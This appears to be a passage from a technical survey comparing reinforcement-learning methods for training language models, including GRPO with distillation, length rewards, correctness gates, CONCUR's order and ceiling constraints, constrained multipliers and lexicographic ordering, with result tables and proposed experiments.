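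Han and colleagues' method, RSTG, applies distillation only to groups in which every answer failed, and weights it by how often the teacher solves the problem. It updates only tokens where the student is uncertain or the two models disagree strongly. Most of the resulting advantages are negative, so the method also trains the student directly on the teacher's correct answers, which shifts the removed probability toward them.

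| Student and subject | GRPO (%) | GRPO with distillation everywhere (%) | RL-ZVP (%) | RSTG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 51.6 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 64.9 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 60.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 71.6 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | 51.9 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 63.5 |

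RSTG is ahead in every row. In code, distillation on every prompt gives most of RSTG's gain over GRPO, so much of that gain comes from having a teacher at all. In mathematics, restricting the teacher to failed prompts seems to matter more.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found a smaller advantage for teachers. It compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which trains a model on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. Both methods were tested on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. ReLIFT scored about 1 point higher on tests with images, but 0.4 to 1.1 points lower on tests with text or video. Training on a teacher's solutions therefore doesn't always work better than using a signal from the model itself.

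Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked more directly at problems too hard for a model. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and picked ten problems the model rarely solved and ten it did not solve within that limit. A teacher wrote detailed solutions to these 20, and the student trained on them before ordinary GRPO. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times.

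Across five models, the procedure raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The procedure also selects which problems to train on, so the solutions may not account for all of the gain. Finding the right 20 problems takes a lot of sampling.

### The evidence on equal terms

The reported gains come from different models, datasets and tests, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which method is best. The table lists one main result for each method, in percentage points.

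| Method | Starting model | Lead over GRPO | Lead over dynamic sampling | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | Qwen3-8B-Base | 5.2 | 5.5 | Same rollouts as GRPO |
| Virtual Reward | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.8 | – | Same rollouts as GRPO |
| P2O | Qwen3-4B | 8.1 | 11.4 | Same rollouts as GRPO, including the search |
| RSTG | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 | – | Adds a 4-billion-parameter teacher |

In the RL-ZVP, P2O and RSTG experiments, plain GRPO has no KL penalty and, as described, no entropy bonus, so all-fail groups contribute no gradient. This amounts to filtering them out without replacement. All three methods beat this weak form of filtering in their own papers, but RL-ZVP did not beat it consistently elsewhere.

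Only the RL-ZVP and P2O studies tested the stronger form, which replaces the dropped prompts. In the two results listed here, dynamic sampling did no better than GRPO, so beating it was not a demanding test. P2O still has the strongest case of the four, because it holds up against GRPO with up to twice as many attempts per problem. RL-ZVP did well on base models, but others have not reproduced that result on instruction-trained models.

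### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would start from one model and a large set of problems that it failed to solve in 256 attempts. Half of these problems would be used for training, along with easier ones, and the other half only for testing. Every method would get the same total number of rollouts, including those used to search for instructions, sample the teacher and replace filtered prompts. The filtered baseline would use dynamic sampling with a batch small enough to allow regular updates. Each method would need several seeds because of the differences between runs reported above.

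The main score would be the share of held-out problems that the trained model solves at least once in 256 new attempts. The untrained model would also need 256 new attempts at the same problems, because some would look newly solved by luck alone. For example, a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts.

If the calculations above are right, models trained with RL-ZVP or the Virtual Reward should solve about as many of these problems as models trained with filtering, and models trained with P2O or distillation should solve more. If RL-ZVP or the Virtual Reward clearly beat filtering, that would be evidence against filtering, because it would mean that penalizing failures on some problems teaches a model something it can use on others.

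## Whether gating is enough to put the task reward first

A correctness gate applies auxiliary rewards only to correct answers, so they can't determine the update when every answer in the group is wrong. When every answer is correct, the auxiliary reward applies to all of them and is the only thing that ranks them. Under standard-deviation normalization, it then affects the update at full strength.

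Developers disagree about whether this is a fault. Problems that a model always solves may be good for teaching brevity, but the model can lose accuracy when training keeps pushing it towards another goal.

### Shortening answers the model already gets right

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, wanted to make use of all-pass groups. They sampled eight answers to every problem in two popular training sets and found a mix of right and wrong answers for only 46.9% of problems in one and 27.1% in the other. For problems above a chosen success rate, they added a relative length reward, which compares each correct answer's length with the average for the group's correct answers and favours shorter ones.

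They applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, average answer length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, and accuracy stayed close to the original. The limit alone reduced length only to 5,719. The accuracy result is partly due to selection, because they picked the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that lost no more than one point on 200 validation problems.

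With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward lowered average accuracy from 62.6% to 60.8%. Most of the loss was on MATH-500, the model's strongest benchmark, where accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.6%. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, it fell by 0.2 points. This pattern would be expected if the length reward mostly lowered accuracy on problems the model had mastered.

Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first train for accuracy alone. In a second stage, they add a length reward of $\lambda(1-L/3072)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, but only if all 32 answers to the problem are right. Answers became 20 to 23% shorter on five benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%.

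Their coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.000002, small enough for the constant in GRPO's denominator, commonly $10^{-6}$, to matter. If the lengths in a group have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the length reward has a spread of about 0.0000002, and the constant shrinks the advantages to about a sixth of their usual size. At a standard deviation of 30 tokens, they shrink to about a fiftieth. If the training software included that constant, the pressure for brevity was weak and weakened further as the answers became closer in length.

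An earlier version, which scored each answer by its position between the shortest and the longest in the group, failed when the model began to leave its reasoning empty and guess. On an easy problem, a lucky guess is the shortest correct answer, so it gets the largest advantage. Without the constant in the denominator, the failed version and the successful one would produce identical advantages in an all-pass group, because both scores fall linearly with length. With the constant, only the successful version's advantages shrink as lengths converge. That may be why it worked, though the failed runs may also have used a different coefficient.

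### When all the answers agree and all are wrong

A gate depends on an accurate test of success. Gwak and Ritter's experiment used a majority vote as the test, so the preference term could also rank groups that agreed on a wrong answer. A checker that tested correctness would have closed the gate for those groups.

The results leave it open whether the preference term helped. Random preference scores gave about a quarter of the real scores' gain over plain voting. In a paired analysis, the real scores beat plain voting by 1.22 points, but the 95% interval, from −0.25 to 2.85, includes zero. On a 4-billion-parameter model, plain voting raised accuracy on the training problems from 55.3% to 60.0%, and adding the preference scores removed that gain. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was the same with or without the preference scores.

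Their supervised experiments are better evidence that correct answers differ in value. In those experiments, a checker had confirmed that every training response was correct. Giving more weight to responses that ranked better on the same kind of measure still raised accuracy by 1.93 points over equal weights (interval 0.44 to 3.44). A rule that treats all correct answers as equal therefore gives up some benefit.

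### Four tasks and five gated rewards

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether gating is enough. The researchers trained one model on equal shares of mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. The task reward for mathematics depended only on whether the answer was right or wrong. For coding it was the share of tests the program passed, and for instruction following and writing it was the weighted share of criteria the response met. Each task also had a gated length reward, which began to fall once an answer exceeded a reference length, usually the average length of the starting model's successful answers. Writing had an additional gated score from a reward model.

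An answer passed the gate if its task reward was at least 0.5. If an answer failed, its auxiliary reward could not exceed its task reward. All rewards had a weight of 1. The baseline was GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, dropping the gated rewards raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

The two tasks had different problems. On mathematics, every correct answer has the maximum task reward, so length alone ranked the correct answers. By the end of training, 16% of the mathematics groups in the update contained only correct answers. On writing, almost no answer reached the maximum, but the auxiliary rewards often favoured the worse of two passing answers. The share of the length reward's variation that opposed the task reward grew from 29% to 60%. In a group whose task rewards all differ,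 this share would be about 75% for an auxiliary reward unrelated to the task.

### Two constraints and a projection

CONCUR changes the auxiliary scores after normalization. Let $p_i$ be the task reward of answer $i$ and $z_i$ its standardized auxiliary score. The method replaces the $z_i$ with the closest scores $v_i$ that satisfy two conditions:

$$\min_v\sum_i(v_i-z_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad
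\begin{cases}v_i\ge v_j & \text{if } p_i>p_j\\ v_i=v_j & \text{if } p_i=p_j=1\end{cases}$$

The first condition, the order constraint, is that an answer with a higher task reward than another cannot get a lower auxiliary score. The second, the ceiling constraint, is that all answers with the maximum task reward get the same auxiliary score.

Two steps give the exact solution. The first replaces the scores of all answers at the maximum with their average. The second sorts the answers by task reward and, wherever a score is lower than the one before it, averages the two, repeating until no score is out of order.

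Take four pieces of writing with task rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. All of them pass the gate, so it changes nothing.

| Answer | Task reward | Auxiliary score | Task, standardized | Auxiliary, standardized | Auxiliary, projected | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.31 | 0.55 | −0.27 | −0.76 | −1.58 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.26 | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.36 | −0.53 |
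| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.78 | −0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 1.88 | 1.06 |

Before the projection, A outranks B although its task reward is lower, and D gets a far larger total than C although both have the maximum task reward. The first step averages the auxiliary scores of C and D, giving (−0.55 + 1.10)/2 = 0.27. A has a higher auxiliary score than B, so the second step averages theirs, giving (0.55 − 1.10)/2 = −0.27. The scores no longer fall as the task reward rises, so the procedure stops. CONCUR does not standardize them again, because that would enlarge whatever variation is left.

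With a right-or-wrong task reward, a group whose answers all pass gets no update. In a mixed group, the projected auxiliary score is the standardized task score multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The update is therefore the same as the task reward would give by itself, except that some groups count up to twice as much. So on mathematics, CONCUR comes close to dropping the length reward.

### Results on three models

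The table shows average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, in that order.

| Treatment of gated rewards | Mathematics | Code | Writing | All 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (GDPO) | 41.3 / 46.6 / 50.2 | 59.0 / 61.6 / 54.8 | 62.3 / 66.2 / 58.6 | 54.3 / 58.4 / 53.9 |
| Half weight | 43.3 / 47.4 / 52.8 | 59.1 / 61.1 / 55.8 | 58.8 / 65.9 / 59.4 | 54.6 / 58.3 / 55.7 |
| Dropped | 49.2 / 55.5 / 59.4 | 60.9 / 62.7 / 62.4 | 57.0 / 61.6 / 49.9 | 56.7 / 60.5 / 57.8 |
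| Order constraint only | 42.2 / 47.4 / 49.0 | 58.3 / 62.5 / 55.6 | 66.8 / 73.8 / 64.0 | 55.5 / 60.3 / 55.5 |
| Both constraints | 48.8 / 56.4 / 56.5 | 59.1 / 63.2 / 61.1 | 68.6 / 73.6 / 61.5 | 58.7 / 64.0 / 59.1 |

The full method has the highest overall average of these five on every model, and it also beat the six other methods that Leng and colleagues tested. In the ablation, the order constraint accounts for the gain in writing and the ceiling constraint for the gain in mathematics. On OLMo, dropping the auxiliary rewards was still better for mathematics and code.

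Mean-only normalization did not solve the problem here. On mathematics, it scored more than six points lower than dropping the auxiliary rewards. It preserves the effect of a small coefficient, but these auxiliary rewards had the same weight as the task reward.

The writing gains depend partly on scoring with the same judge model that supplied the task reward in training. When a second judge scored the same texts, the full method's lead over GDPO shrank from 6.3 to 2.2 points, from 7.4 to 5.6, and from 2.9 to 0.9. Each figure appears to come from a single run.

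The length reward kept answers near the starting model's length, while the benchmarks allowed up to 32,768 tokens, and longer reasoning often helps on hard problems. With CONCUR, mathematics scores rose, but the average length reward of correct mathematics answers fell during training. The benchmark scores do not measure this decline, but a developer who needs short solutions would see it as a failure to teach brevity.

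It is also unclear which groups caused the damage. The ceiling constraint removes the ranking of correct answers in both all-pass and mixed groups, while a filter like DAPO's, which counts correct answers, would remove the all-pass groups but keep the mixed ones. Leng and colleagues removed groups only when every reward in them was identical, so they did not test whether a filter like DAPO's would be enough.

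An adaptive version of CONCUR lifts the ceiling constraint for an auxiliary reward that tends to agree with the task reward when two passing answers have different task rewards. Its overall averages were within a point of the standard version's. The measured agreement was weak, ranging from −0.07 to +0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but with enough data even a tiny positive value counts as significant. On Qwen3-8B, a value of 0.011 was enough to lift the constraint for code, and the code score was 2.4 points lower than with the constraint always on. Lifting the constraint also assumes that agreement below the maximum task reward carries over to answers at the maximum, where nobody can check it.

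### Making correctness a constraint

Constrained optimization states the priority as a target. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with brevity as the objective and correctness, format and integer answers as constraints:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_{\text{brevity}}(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(J_k(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

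$J_k$ is how often the model violates constraint $k$, and $d_k$ is the rate the developer allows. As in Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, the multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises while the model misses its target and falls once the model meets it. The researchers scale the weights of the objective and the constraints so they add up to 1.

These weights still have an effect in a tied group only if the software normalizes each reward before applying the weights. Girgis and colleagues recommend that order because raising one multiplier otherwise changes the influence of all the other terms.

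| Method | 1.5B: correct (tokens) | 3B: correct (tokens) | 7B: correct (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Multipliers, combined before normalizing | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Multipliers, normalized before combining | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |

The comparison is fairest for the smallest model, where the recommended method was 8.3 points more accurate than GDPO at almost the same length. At 7 billion parameters it was 11.9 points more accurate, but its responses were twice as long, so part of the difference comes from favoring accuracy over brevity.

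Girgis and colleagues also compared constraints with a hard gate, in a driving simulator. The gated reward was zero if the planned route broke any of four rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Training on it lowered the overall score in ordinary scenes from 0.651 to 0.612, while soft constraints with a target of 99% compliance raised it to 0.774. They attribute the gate's poor result to the loss of signal whenever a route breaks any rule, which is another case of gating's cold-start problem.

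A multiplier depends on the average over a batch, so it does not adjust for individual groups. In a group where every answer is wrong, the brevity term still favours the shortest one, with a weight set by the multipliers. That weight shrinks towards zero when the model is far from its accuracy target, but if the model meets the target on average, the weight can be substantial even on problems the model never solves.

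### Strict priority between policies

Lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for policies. With $J_1$ the expected task reward and $J_2$ the expected auxiliary reward, the second objective counts only within

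$$\Pi_1=\{\pi:\;J_1(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}J_1(\pi')-\epsilon\}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is how much task reward the developer is willing to lose. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the constraint is the same one that Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization places on curiosity. Unlike a constraint with a fixed target, this one does not require the developer to know in advance what level of success is possible.

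Their policy-gradient version comes down to a weighted sum with changing weights. For two rewards, the update is

$$(\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla J_1+\beta_2\,\nabla J_2$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are learning rates and the multiplier $\lambda$ grows if the task reward drops below the level already reached. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ shrinks towards zero over training, so the auxiliary reward acts ever more slowly. In an all-fail or all-pass group, only the second term remains, and its slow rate limits the damage unless GRPO normalizes the combined reward.

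Skalse and colleagues prove convergence under conditions that are hard to meet in large models. A related algorithm, based on estimated action values, allows a small tolerance $\tau$ at each decision, which can add up to a loss of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss can reach 1, which is the entire reward for a task that gives a reward of 1 for success. The guarantees also cover only the final policy, not behaviour during training.

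Ranking single answers lexicographically can leave the original problem in place. If the auxiliary reward breaks every tie in the task reward, it alone determines the ranking in groups where all answers fail or all pass.

Versions for language models depart from the definition. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas, which it scores on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, the reward counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns at most 5. Secondary criteria have no effect in groups where every idea meets at least four primary criteria, but in groups where only some do, the formula can rank an idea that meets fewer primary criteria above one that meets more.

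*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sends each answer to a teacher model that specializes in the answer's most important deficiency, and adjusts that teacher's corrections where they oppose those of a higher-priority specialist. This gives a failed answer a training signal even if every answer in its group failed, but it requires a good specialist for each objective.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts gradients instead. It argues that weighted sums need expert knowledge and extensive tuning, and that searching over many weightings takes too much computation as the number of objectives grows. Projecting an auxiliary gradient so that it does not oppose the task gradient makes sense in a mixed group. In a tied group the task gradient is zero, so the projection would leave the auxiliary gradient unchanged.

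### What each form does in each group

The table applies when the task reward is right-or-wrong and the auxiliary reward varies within the group. The weighted sum and the gate use GRPO's usual normalization, and the multiplier acts after normalization.

| Form of priority | All wrong | Mixed | All right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Auxiliary reward decides at full size | Coefficient works roughly as intended | Auxiliary reward decides at full size | Tuning does not fix tied groups |
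| Gate | No update | Auxiliary reward ranks the right answers | Auxiliary reward decides at full size | No help towards a first success |
| Gate with order and ceiling constraints | No update | Right answers rank equally, above wrong ones | No update | Right answers stop improving on the auxiliary goal |
| Constraint with multiplier | Auxiliary reward decides at a learned weight | Both act at learned weights | Auxiliary reward decides at a learned weight | Someone must choose a reachable target |
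| Lexicographic order of policies | Auxiliary reward acts slowly | Task reward comes first | Auxiliary reward acts slowly | Slow learning and a tolerance to set |

For a length reward on mathematics, the third row is the safest choice if only accuracy matters. A developer who also wants shorter answers needs the second or fourth row, and has to accept that much of the pressure to shorten them will come from all-pass groups.

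Graded rewards complicate the gated rows. CONCUR equalizes auxiliary scores only at the maximum task reward. If eight programs each pass 60% of their tests, they all pass the gate and neither constraint applies, so length alone ranks them, with its effect at full size. Leng and colleagues leave such ties alone because they may be due to sampling chance, and another attempt might have scored higher. But a model can also get stuck at 60%, and then the tie will recur every time.

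### Comparing the forms on the same programs

Coding would allow a direct comparison, because researchers can score the same programs either by the share of tests they pass or with a single point for passing all of them. A useful experiment would train one model under both scoring rules with the same gated length reward, and compare a plain gate, a gate with all-pass groups filtered out, the two CONCUR constraints, and a multiplier. The multiplier's target could be the success rate of a run with no length reward. Each arm would need several seeds and several length coefficients, so that researchers could compare accuracy at equal length.

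Under the all-or-nothing rule, if the filtered arm matched CONCUR, that would mean the harm comes from the all-pass groups and a filter is enough. If it did no better than the plain gate, that would mean the harm comes from ranking correct answers in mixed groups.

Under the graded rule, the logs should record groups tied at the maximum separately from groups tied below it. If removing the length reward from the lower ties also raised the pass rate, the ceiling constraint would have to cover every tie.
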